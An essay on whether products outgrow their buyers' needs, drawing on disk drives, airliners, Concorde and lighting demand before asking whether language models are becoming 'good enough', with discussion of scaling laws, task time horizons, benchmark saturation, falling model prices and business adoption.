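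Real prices sometimes follow this pattern. The average personal computer cost about $2,000 from 1992 to 1996, while computing power more than quadrupled, and the price of video recorders held steady from 1990 to 1997 as makers added features every year. But Adner and Levinthal had these histories in mind when they built the model, so the match isn't a test of it. Nor does a stable price establish that buyers had enough. The model assumes that each buyer's minimum never changes, but Adner and Levinthal point out that this wasn't true of personal computers. New software such as Windows 95 needed faster machines, so someone who paid $2,000 in 1996 may have needed all the extra power.

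### Disk drives

The best-known evidence that products can improve beyond what their buyers need comes from hard disk drives. Christensen (1993) found in *The Rigid Disk Drive Industry* that the leading manufacturers worked hard on the components their main customers wanted, and so missed new parts of the market. Smaller drives held less data, so makers of large computers had little use for them. New companies sold them to makers of smaller computers instead.

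In *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997), Christensen argued that disk drives eventually offered more capacity than the market needed. By the late 1980s, 5.25-inch drives held several times as much as the typical desktop computer required. The 3.5-inch drives held less, but enough, and computer makers switched to them even though each megabyte cost more. This fits Simon's account of satisficing on several traits, because both kinds of drive had enough capacity and computer makers chose between them by size.

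Christensen's measure of need was weak, however. He used the capacity that manufacturers fitted to a typical mid-priced computer. People bought that amount at the prices of the day, but they might have used much more if it had cost less. The switch to smaller drives is better evidence that buyers had enough, because computer makers gave up cheap capacity to save space. Even so, it shows only that they valued a smaller drive more than the extra megabytes.

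Critics have mostly attacked Christensen's wider theory of why leading companies fail. In 2014 the historian Jill Lepore argued in the *New Yorker* that he had handpicked his cases and misjudged some of them. Seagate, which he presented as a victim of the smaller drives, remained one of the largest drive makers for decades. Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh (2015) asked experts about 77 cases from Christensen's books and found that only seven matched every part of the theory, including the claim that products had outrun customers' needs. Overshooting may have happened in desktop disk drives, but these results give reason to doubt that it happens to products in general.

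Buyers of disk drives didn't stay satisfied either. A typical desktop computer of 1988 had a few tens of megabytes of disk space, which was plenty for documents and spreadsheets but would hold only a few minutes of video. The total capacity that manufacturers shipped grew by about 73 per cent a year over a long period and reached a zettabyte (10²¹ bytes) in 2012, according to the Computer History Museum's *1996*, a page on the industry's history. A zettabyte was about 140 gigabytes for every person alive at the time.

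The manufacturers gained little from this. Their combined revenue was about $30 billion in 2014, roughly the same as in 1996. Morgenstern (2003), in *Hard Disk Makers Hope for a Break*, reported from an industry conference where executives hoped progress would slow so their profit margins could recover. As in Adner and Levinthal's model, competition kept performance rising even though it brought in no more money. But buyers did not yet have enough storage, since they bought far more each year as it got cheaper.

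### Why airliners stopped getting faster

Airliner speed looks like a much stronger case of buyers having enough, because it has hardly changed for more than 60 years. The table gives each aircraft's approximate cruising speed and how long it would take to fly 5,500 kilometres, about the distance from London to New York, nonstop at that speed.

| Airliner | Entered service | Cruising speed (km/h) | Hours for 5,500 km |
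|---|---|---|---|
| Douglas DC-3 | 1936 | 300 | 18.3 |
| Douglas DC-7 | 1953 | 580 | 9.5 |
| Boeing 707 | 1958 | 900 | 6.1 |
| Boeing 747 | 1970 | 900 | 6.1 |
| Concorde | 1976 | 2,150 | 2.6 |
| Boeing 787 | 2011 | 900 | 6.1 |

Airliners tripled their speed in 22 years and, apart from Concorde, have not become faster since. Passengers have less to gain from more speed than they once did. Going from 300 to 900 kilometres per hour saves about 12 hours on this route, while tripling the speed again would save only four. Faster flight also does not shorten the time people spend travelling to airports and queuing in them. But four hours is still a lot to someone with a meeting in New York, so passengers probably did not stop caring about speed when airliners reached 900 kilometres per hour.

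Jet airliners all stopped getting faster at the same point because drag rises steeply near the speed of sound. Air speeds up as it flows over a wing, so an aircraft flying at Mach 0.85, or 85 per cent of the speed of sound, already has supersonic air over parts of its wings. This air slows abruptly in a shock wave, which wastes energy and can make the flow behind it break away from the wing. The shock waves get stronger as the aircraft approaches the speed of sound. Swept-back wings delay the rise in drag, which is how the 707 could fly so much faster than a propeller aircraft, but they don't remove it.

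Flying well past the speed of sound takes a lot of fuel. In steady level flight, drag equals the aircraft's weight divided by its lift-to-drag ratio. This ratio was about 17 for the 747 and a little over 7 for Concorde at twice the speed of sound, so Concorde had more than twice as much drag per tonne. Concorde's engines were very efficient at that speed, but the aircraft carried only about 100 people and used roughly three times as much fuel per passenger as a 747.

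Airlines have also turned down smaller increases in speed. In the early 1960s the American manufacturer Convair offered a jet slightly faster than the 707 but built only 37. In 2001 Boeing proposed the Sonic Cruiser, which would have flown at up to Mach 0.98 and saved as much as an hour on an Atlantic crossing. Airlines preferred lower running costs, so Boeing dropped the project at the end of 2002 and instead developed the 787, which flies at the usual speed and burns about 20 per cent less fuel than the aircraft it replaced.

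Selection had moved from speed to fuel efficiency. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, calculated that new airliners in 2019 burned 41 per cent less fuel than those of 1970 to carry the same load the same distance. Fuel efficiency thus improved by about 1 per cent a year for half a century, while cruising speed stayed about the same. Airlines choose the aircraft and pay for the fuel, and most of their passengers look for cheap tickets.

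### What people paid for Concorde

Concorde is a more direct test of whether passengers wanted more speed. It carried its first passengers in 1976 and halved the flight time between New York and London, as *Supersonic Flight Didn't End With Concorde* (National Geographic, 2026) recounts. In 1997 a return ticket on that route cost $7,995, more than 30 times the cheapest scheduled fare. Someone who chose Concorde over the cheapest fare paid about $7,700 extra to save seven hours on the round trip, or $1,100 an hour. Many passengers would otherwise have flown first class, so they paid a smaller premium for speed, and some were paying for champagne and the experience. Still, the airlines sold enough tickets to keep the aircraft flying for 27 years.

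Concorde sales didn't cover the cost of developing the aircraft, which the British and French governments paid. Pan Am, TWA and most of the other airlines that had reserved Concordes gave up their places, and only the two national airlines ever flew it, with 14 aircraft between them. British Airways eventually made money on its flights, but only because it never had to cover the development cost.

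Passengers still wanted more speed after airliners reached 900 kilometres per hour. If a supersonic seat cost the same as an ordinary one, hardly anyone would choose the slower flight. Selection for speed stopped because supersonic flight was too expensive and, on many routes, illegal.

### The ban and its repeal

An aircraft flying faster than sound makes shock waves along its length. On the way down, these merge into two sudden changes of pressure, which people hear as a sonic boom. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ran test flights over the public in the 1960s and 1970s, and people on the ground objected strongly. In 1973, before Concorde began carrying passengers, the agency banned civil supersonic flight over the United States except with special authorisation.

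The FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), a proposal to lift the ban, explains that the aim in 1973 was to protect people from booms, not to forbid speed. Researchers couldn't identify a level of boom that the public would accept, so the agency banned any speed above Mach 1. Airlines couldn't fly supersonic across the country even if nobody on the ground could hear it, so manufacturers had little reason to develop a quiet supersonic aircraft.

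The ban can't explain everything, because supersonic flight over the ocean stayed legal, and no company replaced Concorde after 2003 even between London and New York, the best route for a supersonic airliner. But the ban also made supersonic aircraft more expensive. Without overland routes, a manufacturer could expect to sell fewer of them, so each would have to carry a larger share of the development cost.

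In June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban, and the agency published its proposal on 2 July 2026, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026). The proposed rule would limit noise instead of speed, by capping the change in air pressure at the ground at 0.11 pounds per square foot (about 5 pascals). Concorde's boom was around 2 pounds per square foot, about 18 times the limit.

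Pilots can meet this limit with a technique called Mach cutoff. Sound travels at about 295 metres per second in the cold air at cruising altitude and about 340 in the warmer air near the ground. The boom bends upwards as it enters the warmer air, and if the aircraft is flying slower than the speed of sound at the ground, the boom turns back before it reaches the ground. In still air this allows speeds up to about Mach 1.15 (340/295). Boom Supersonic, an American company, demonstrated the technique with its small XB-1 test aircraft in February 2025.

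Mach 1.15 is about 1,220 kilometres per hour. Flying at that speed would save a little over an hour on a 4,000-kilometre flight across the United States. Boom Supersonic plans to fly its airliner, Overture, at Mach 1.7, which would save more than two hours. At that speed the boom would reach the ground, so Overture would have to slow down over land. NASA built its X-59 research aircraft to make a softer boom, but the FAA would not allow even a soft boom above the new limit until it has more evidence.

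The agency calls its proposal a first step. The president's order gives it until June 2027 to set limits on take-off and landing noise, which it still has to do. It doesn't expect anyone to apply for certification of a supersonic airliner based on the first rule alone. An international standard for quieter booms isn't due until 2031.

*Message from Founder and CEO Blake Scholl* announced that United Airlines had agreed to buy 15 of Boom Supersonic's Overture aircraft, with options on another 35. In October 2026, United's chief executive, Scott Kirby, said that the aircraft would miss its 2029 target, according to EconoTimes' *United CEO Says Boom Supersonic's Overture Will Miss Its 2029 Target* (2026).

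On 21 November the company ran the core of its engine for the first time. Ryan (2026) reports in *Boom Supersonic Fires Prototype Engine Core for First Time* that the same core will first be used in 42-megawatt gas turbines that generate electricity for AI data centres. Deliveries are planned from mid-2027. The travel blog View from the Wing puts the first order at 1.21 gigawatts, or about 29 turbines, and more than a billion dollars' worth of sales is supposed to help pay for the airliner. The blog is sceptical, and lists engines, certification, airport noise, running costs and a shortage of routes with enough rich passengers as problems that ending the ban would not solve. Most of these problems are about cost, as Concorde's were.

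### Cheap light

Unlike high speed, light became cheap enough to show how much of it people would use. Its inflation-adjusted price in Britain fell more than 3,000-fold between 1800 and 2000, so if there is a point at which buyers have enough light, it should be visible by now.

Tsao, Waide and Saunders (2008), in *The World's Appetite for Light*, found no sign of one. They collected estimates of light use from three centuries and six continents and fitted a very simple formula:

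light per person = 0.0072 × income per person / price of light

The formula implies that people always spend about 0.7 per cent of their income on light, so they use twice as much when the price halves or their income doubles. The price and income elasticities of demand are the percentage changes in use that go with a 1 per cent change in price or income. Both are 1 in size here, but they would be zero for people who had all the light they wanted.

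In *The Long Run Demand for Lighting*, Fouquet and Pearson (2012) used the British part of the record to reach a different conclusion. The last column shows the share of income that people spent on light, based on the paper's prices multiplied by its estimates of use. Prices are in pounds of the year 2000.

| Year | Price of a million lumen-hours | Lumen-hours per person per year | Share of income spent on light |
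|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | £8,000 | 1,100 | 0.5% |
| 1850 | £2,600 | 13,000 | 2.3% |
| 1900 | £250 | 255,000 | 2.0% |
| 1950 | £18 | 3.1 million | 1.0% |
| 2000 | £2.50 | 13 million | 0.2% |

In 1800 the average person used as much light in a day as a wax candle gives in 14 minutes. By 1900 this had risen to the light of a 60-watt filament bulb for an hour, and by 2000 to that of ten such bulbs for five hours, counting offices and streets as well as homes. But the share of income spent on light in 2000 was a tenth of what it had been in 1900. From 1950 to 2000 spending per person also fell, from about £56 to £33, although incomes tripled.

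Use per person rose about 230-fold in the nineteenth century but only 50-fold in the twentieth. If the income and price elasticities had both been 1, it would have risen less than 60-fold in the nineteenth century and about 500-fold in the twentieth. Fouquet and Pearson estimate that the income elasticity climbed from about 0.7 in the early nineteenth century to 3.5 in the 1890s, then fell to about 0.3 by 2000. The price elasticity peaked at 1.7 and fell to about 0.6. Fouquet (2016), in *Lessons from energy history for climate policy*, reports a similar rise and fall in the income elasticity of British demand for energy services.

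These estimates are rough. Fouquet and Pearson discarded some results for the 1850s and 1860s that made no sense, and they concede that their method could have produced some of the pattern. The two teams also disagree about how much light Britain used in 2000. Tsao and colleagues put it at 46 million lumen-hours per person, three and a half times the figure in the table.

Even with the higher figure, the formula fits Britain poorly. In Tsao and colleagues' data, British light use per person rose about 170-fold in the twentieth century, while their formula gives about 1,100-fold. It predicts a third of the actual use in 1900 and more than twice the actual use in 2000. A two- or threefold error looks small when fitting data that span five orders of magnitude, but it is large enough to hide most of the weakening that Fouquet and Pearson found.

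Demand for light has weakened but not disappeared. With a price elasticity of 0.6, halving the price of light raises its use by about half. According to Tsao and colleagues, Americans used 136 million lumen-hours each in 2001, nearly three times the figure for Britain. The price of light was about the same in both countries, and American incomes were only 40 per cent higher. If the British had enough light in 2000, that amount was enough for British buildings and habits, not for people in general.

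Tsao himself expects demand for light to have limits. In Sandia National Laboratories' *LEDs promise brighter future, not necessarily greener*, he says there is no reason to fear that better lamps "will keep us perpetually bathed in light", since newer ones can put light exactly where and when people need it. A lamp that lights only the desk gives its owner the same benefit with fewer lumens, so light use could fall.

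### New products and new wants

The Victorians' demand for light grew fastest as light was becoming cheap. If they had wanted only a fixed amount, its growth would have slowed instead. Fouquet and Pearson suggest that a little light only makes the darkness less unpleasant, while much more lets people work, study and go out at night. Once gas and kerosene lamps made this possible, people wanted light for things they had not previously done after dark. By about 1950 these activities were ordinary, and people spent extra income on other things.

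Buyers' minimum requirements for disk drives rose when people began to keep photographs and films on their computers. Adner and Levinthal give the example of home video cameras. Once buyers would accept nothing bigger than a palm-sized model, the ten-pound cameras of the early 1990s became unsaleable. They add that a company that can raise its customers' minimum requirements can delay the stage at which it has to improve its product without charging more for it.

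A new use can also lower the performance that buyers need. When people started buying computers for the internet in 1997, many needed less power than existing software required, and machines costing under $1,000 suddenly sold well. Makers then improved these cheap computers until the machines began to replace the expensive ones.

The economists Masanao Aoki and Hiroshi Yoshikawa (2002) extended this idea to the whole economy. In their model, demand for each product grows quickly at first and then levels off, and the economy keeps growing only because new products arrive. Households that have all the refrigerators they want may still spend more next year on something that nobody sold when they bought their refrigerators. On this account, there is no obvious limit to the number of different things people will want.

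The argument works better for spending as a whole than for any particular product. Video gave disk-drive makers new customers, but flash memory later took over in laptops, where its speed and toughness mattered more than cheap capacity. People still wanted to store more data, but much of the benefit went to flash. A manufacturer whose customers have enough can't count on its own product being what they want next.

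The same may be happening with light. Tsao and colleagues counted only the light that people use to see other things, not the light from televisions, phones and other screens. In their figures, someone who turns off the lamp and reads on a phone is using less light. Lamp makers lose a little business when people do this, and screen makers have a new reason to improve brightness and battery life.

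## Whether language models are good enough yet

In *When will language models be good enough?*, the computer scientist Colin Raffel (2026) suggests that language models may follow the same course as airliners, which stopped getting faster when more speed cost too much. Raffel finds it hard to imagine great benefits from better models where current ones already help. Someone who wants a taco recipe, he writes, hardly needs a model that can settle mathematical conjectures. When the programmer Simon Willison asked Anthropic's Fable model to fix a small display bug, it built its own system for running the app and taking screenshots before it changed two lines of code. Raffel thinks a weaker model with suitable tools would have done the job better.

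Raffel also doubts that developers can keep paying for improvement. He cites an Epoch AI estimate that the cost of training a leading model grows about fivefold a year, and leaked documents that put OpenAI's training costs at roughly $10 billion. At that rate, the costs would reach $250 billion in two years and exceed the world's annual economic output in six. Spending growth therefore has to slow soon, however good the models are.

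Models could keep improving even if spending grew more slowly. Raffel cites another Epoch AI estimate, that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a developer with a fixed budget would gain the equivalent of 2.8 times more computation with each passing year, compared with about 14 times if spending also grew fivefold annually. Progress on a fixed budget would therefore be about 40 per cent as fast on a logarithmic scale, assuming researchers could keep finding such savings without running ever larger experiments.

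Michael Black, a director of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany, expects demand to level off for a different reason. People do most of today's jobs, so software that takes over those jobs needs no more than human-level intelligence. Once a freely available model reaches that level, companies can adapt it cheaply and have little reason to pay for training another. Black compares this with personal computers, which people kept upgrading in the 1990s because new software ran slowly on old machines. Once ordinary machines could easily handle email, video and web browsing, buyers lost interest in the latest Intel chip. He expects developers to keep training specialised and superhuman models, but thinks "commodity AI" will satisfy most needs.

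Human level covers a wide range of ability, however. Employers pay very good engineers much more than mediocre ones, so they value ability well above the average. They also form teams to solve problems that no member could solve alone. Black's argument is strongest for work where a correct result leaves nothing to improve, such as copying an address from a form.

### What a tenfold larger model gains

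Developers can predict fairly well how much a language model's prediction error will fall if they make it larger. They train it on text divided into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and measure its loss. This is the average of −ln q, where q is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A scaling law is a fitted formula for how the loss falls as the model, the training text or the amount of computation grows. The best-known one comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), in which Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models:

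L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the loss.
- N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the model, and D is the number of tokens in its training text.
- E is the floor, the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text.
- A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited text.

The DeepMind team estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. It used its results to design a model called Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text. The table shows what the formula gives if the model grows but the amount of training text stays the same.

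| Parameters | Extra loss from limited size | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 0.083 | 1.937 |
| 700 billion | 0.038 | 1.891 |
| 7 trillion | 0.017 | 1.871 |
| 70 trillion | 0.008 | 1.861 |

The first tenfold increase in model size takes about ten times as much computation and cuts the loss by 0.045, or 2.3 per cent. The second cuts it by 0.021 and the third by less than 0.01. A developer would get a lower loss by enlarging the training text as well, but making both ten times as large takes about 100 times the computation and brings the loss down only to 1.814.

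In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI reconstructed much of DeepMind's data from a published graph and found that DeepMind's values fitted it badly. Their own fit has a floor of 1.82, with α at 0.35 and β at 0.37. It predicts almost the same reduction in loss from a tenfold larger model, 0.045, but puts Chinchilla only 0.157 above the floor, instead of 0.247. The correction raised the floor by nearly three times as much as a tenfold increase in size would reduce the loss, so these experiments don't establish how close a model is to the limit. The floor also depends on which text researchers use and how they divide it into tokens, and many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, so neither set of values describes the models of 2026.

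Even if we knew the floor exactly, we would learn little from it about usefulness. The floor exists because text is partly unpredictable. Nobody can be sure, for example, how a stranger will finish the sentence "My favourite colour is". A perfect predictor would still get many such words wrong, and those errors would not matter. But "437 × 862 =" has one right answer, and a model that has learned to multiply can give it. Suppose one token in a thousand has a single right answer like this, and training cuts the loss on those tokens from 3 to 0.1. The model now gives the right token a probability of 90 per cent instead of 5, but its overall loss has fallen by only 0.0029.

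After training a model to predict text, developers also use reinforcement learning to reward it for solving problems. The floor on prediction error doesn't limit how many problems the model can learn to solve.

### How small errors add up

A job with many steps depends heavily on the error rate of each one. If every step succeeds with probability p and any mistake ruins the job, a model gets through n steps with probability pⁿ. The number of steps it completes half the time is therefore

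n = ln 0.5 / ln p

| Success at each step | Steps completed half the time | Steps completed 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Raising a model's score on a test of single steps from 99 to 99.9 per cent lets it finish jobs ten times as long. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this relationship to argue that tests of short questions understate progress. They reason that employers pay people for their time, so a model's economic value may depend on how long a job it can finish.

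Under this formula, if the error at each step fell with model size at the same rate as the size term in the 2022 scaling law, doing jobs ten times as long would require a model about 870 times as large (10^(1/0.34)). That might still be worth paying for, since a program that can finish a month's project is worth more than one that can finish a morning's. But Raffel's objection about cost remains, unless developers find cheaper ways to reduce errors than building bigger models.

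Sinha and colleagues also tested whether the error rate stays constant, as the formula assumes. They gave each model a long list of five-letter words, each paired with a number. In each turn they named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. All but the smallest models almost always got the first turn right, but within 15 turns even the best of them, a 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3, had made a mistake in more than half its runs. A model with a constant 99 per cent success rate per turn would have taken 69 turns to reach that point.

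The models became less accurate as the job went on, whereas people usually get better at a repetitive job with practice. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier answers that each model could see. When they corrected all the earlier answers, very large models were still nearly perfect at turn 100. The more mistakes they inserted, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, and this was true of larger models too. They suggest this happens because the models are trained to continue a text, so a record full of errors makes further errors more likely.

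Versions of Qwen3 trained to write out their reasoning before answering didn't have this problem, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Writing out the reasoning also helped models do more in a single turn. Several very large models could not reliably add more than six numbers without it. OpenAI's GPT-5, writing out its reasoning, added 2,176 numbers with at least 80 per cent success, which corresponds to about one error in 10,000 steps. Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 120.

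These models are all from 2025, and people would normally use a spreadsheet to add up numbers. Real jobs have many more ways to go wrong, but they also let a worker notice and fix mistakes, which the formula leaves out. For example, a programmer who runs the code after every change can finish a long project despite making errors every hour.

### How long a task models can finish

The research nonprofit METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures the length of real software tasks that models can complete. METR pays experienced professionals to attempt each task and records how long they take when they succeed. It then has a model attempt each task six times and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time. The model's time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. A two-hour horizon means that the model succeeds about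 half the time at tasks that take a skilled newcomer two hours. The model usually finishes several times faster than the human.

| Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | about a working week |

The two Claude figures come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had forecast in January that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a one in five chance of more than 40. By early March she thought this much too cautious. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. The figure for GPT-6 Astra comes from press coverage of that update, *AI Can Now Finish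 a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which also gives a doubling time of 3.6 months. At that pace the horizon grows tenfold in a year.

The individual figures are much less certain than the trend. The 95 per cent confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that were hard enough for it. Only five of the 31 long tasks in the 228-task set that METR (2026) introduced in January had measured human times, and the rest relied on estimates. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

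Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 models and found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes were about as hard for the models as tasks that take 30. A model could therefore go from a 3-minute to a 30-minute time horizon with little real improvement, while the same tenfold increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours took much more. Some of the early exponential growth in time horizons came from crossing this range, but the recent growth did not, because the leading models had passed it by 2025.

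A time horizon is also a poor guide to reliability. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Under the step formula, every task of the same length would have the same chance of success, and trying again would always help, but it didn't help on the third that GPT-5 failed every time.

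METR's tasks are mostly self-contained, with results a program can check, and models do worse on messier work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the November update included jobs that call for judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

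Ramez Naam thinks the gap between such tasks and real work is enormous. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), he compared horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. At 80 per cent success, the extrapolated horizon for the best models of September was 26.7 hours. This was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about 9 minutes. When Naam matched the models more closely, the ratios fell to 33 and 41.

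The comparison exaggerates the gap if some of the internal requests were impossible, an objection that Naam discusses. If a fifth of requests are impossible, even a perfect model can't exceed 80 per cent success, however short the tasks. The extrapolated horizons may also be wrong, because they are predicted from other test scores. Still, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found something similar on a smaller scale. Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own office, and none met the standard it expects of employees. So for at least some employers, models have not yet reached the human level that Black considers good enough.

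### Why test scores flatten

Scores on older tests have stopped rising mostly because the tests leave little room for improvement, not because the models have reached their limits. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from real software projects, each with tests that check whether a proposed fix works. Fast Company Middle East's *The era of 'good enough' AI has arrived* cites Stanford University's AI Index, which found that the best models' scores on this set rose from 60 per cent to nearly 100 per cent of the human baseline within a year. Even a much better model could now gain only a few points.

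Mistakes in a test can lower the highest possible score. Suppose 30 of a test's 500 problems have faulty checks that reject correct fixes. A perfect programmer would score 94 per cent. Two models that solve 98 and 99.5 per cent of the sound problems would score 92.1 and 93.5, which looks like a tie, although the first fails four times as often on those problems. In February 2026 OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). OpenAI had found that many of the checks it audited rejected correct solutions and that models had seen some of the problems during training. Because faulty checks lower scores and familiar problems raise them, a flat score can hide both effects.

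Test makers respond with harder tests. The coding company Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) tests whether the people who maintain a project would accept a model's change, which requires readable code as well as code that works. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scored 49.1 per cent on it in November. Most tasks in METR's original set took people eight hours or less, and its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called for much longer ones to keep up with the models.

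Mathematics scores can stay flat while models improve a great deal, because a model that answers every question on a university exam can get no higher mark, whatever else it can prove. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI described the proof in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) and published a version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. An AI-written refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis appeared the same month. Computer scientists had based many results about which problems are hard on that hypothesis, as Lance Fortnow explained in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also found with AI, followed in November.

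These proofs rule out a general plateau in models' abilities by 2026, but they don't show that models were improving equally fast at everything. A computer can check a proof or a program, so developers can automatically reward a model for millions of correct attempts. They can't easily do that for a choice of research topic, which may take years to turn out well or badly. This difference helps explain how models could settle famous conjectures in the same season that METR's staff found none of the models' test designs useful.

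### The falling price of a fixed ability

A buyer who is satisfied with today's models can expect to pay far less for the same ability next year. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) calculated the lowest cost of reaching a given score on each of five tests at different dates. That cost fell by about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 per cent on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did the same for 0.04 cents a question.

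The price of a new ability falls fastest at first, at a rate equivalent to 75-fold a year, and two years later the rate is 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a level of ability can charge extra for it until competitors catch up. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), the full report, covers mathematics, science and games of skill. Costs fell faster for mathematics than for games.

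A reader called Mira pointed out in a comment on the summary that test scores leave out much of what companies pay for, including failed attempts and people to check the results, and predicted that the full cost of finished work would fall much more slowly. Another reader, Nils Lehr, asked how much of the fall in cost came from investors covering AI companies' losses. Subsidies can explain only a small part of the largest declines. Even if OpenAI sold GPT-5.6 Luna at a tenth of what it cost to run, the cost per question would still have fallen more than 70-fold.

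Falling prices give buyers a reason to wait, whether or not they are satisfied with current models. At the average rate of decline, a buyer who can put off a task for a year saves 92 per cent of the cost.

### What buyers choose

The strongest evidence that language models are good enough would be buyers turning down better models they could easily afford. Many companies do choose cheaper models. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported that American businesses were adopting Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The companies found them cheap, easy to adapt and good at their work, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The report names Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The chairs want to restrict these models, so they had a reason to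 stress how widely companies use them.

Market shares depend on which customers researchers count. Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), in *State of AI*, studied usage on OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers switch easily between hundreds of models. Open-weight models handled about a third of the text there by late 2025. The investment firm Menlo Ventures (2025), in *The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*, put their share among larger businesses at 11 per cent, down from 19 per cent a year earlier. Neither source is neutral, because OpenRouter attracts people who like to try different models, and Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, which sells closed models. Both figures are a year old. Open-weight models' share of usage also overstates their share of spending, because they cost much less for the same amount of text.

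Buying a cheap model doesn't mean settling for a fixed level of ability. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models in early December. A company that adopted it in December got roughly the ability that only the most expensive models had offered in September. If such companies had been satisfied with the ability they already had, they could have stayed with the open-weight models of 2025, which cost even less to run.

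Estimates of price sensitivity vary too. Aubakirova and colleagues found that, across models on OpenRouter, a 10 per cent lower price went with only about 0.5 to 0.7 per cent more usage. But expensive models are usually better, so this comparison partly reflects how much people value quality. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) estimated a much stronger short-run response, with a price elasticity just above 1.

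A more expensive model can be cheaper overall when the cost of checking its work is included. Suppose an employee needs five minutes, worth $5, to check each answer. One model costs a cent per answer and is right half the time, while another costs a dollar and is right 90 per cent of the time. If the employee keeps asking until an answer is right, each correct answer costs an average of $10.02 with the first model (2 × $5.01) and $6.67 with the second ($6.00/0.9). If a program can check the answers for free, the averages fall to 2 cents and $1.11, making the first model much cheaper.

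Max Weinbach, an analyst quoted by Fast Company Middle East, makes a similar point about individuals. He thinks nearly everyone would rather pay $20 a month for answers that are almost certain to be right the first time than run a small model six times, even if that costs almost nothing. He also says that small models fail at demanding jobs such as building software from a description. Raffel, by contrast, cites many reports that recent open-weight models with good supporting software are useful coding agents, close to the leading closed models of late 2025. Both can be right, because Raffel is describing models with carefully built supporting software, which most users won't build.

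### Do cheap models end the demand for better ones?

People clearly use cheap models for some work they would otherwise give to expensive ones. Azeem Azhar, who writes the newsletter Exponential View, told Fast Company that nobody needs a Nobel-level scientist to appeal a parking ticket. He compares the most capable models to an 8K television, whose extra sharpness most viewers can barely see. If most of the work people give to AI is as easy as appealing a parking ticket, the developers of the best models will have fewer sales to cover their rising training costs.

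In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, the economist Alex Tabarrok (2026) considers this threat smaller than it looks, because the leading developers also keep cutting the price of each level of ability. OpenAI, one of those developers, made GPT-5.6 Luna, the model behind the 725-fold fall. A buyer with a simple task may therefore stay with a leading developer, but pay too little to contribute much towards training the next model.

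Cheaper AI can also increase total spending on it. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* calls this the Jevons paradox, after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who noticed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. Spending rises only if the price elasticity is above 1. If the price falls 13-fold and the elasticity is 1.1, usage rises nearly 17-fold and spending rises by 29 per cent. At an elasticity of 0.06, about what the OpenRouter comparison suggests, spending would fall by 91 per cent. At 1.7, the peak for British lighting, it would rise sixfold. The short-run estimates for AI may understate the long-run elasticity, because people need time to find new uses, as the Victorians did with light.

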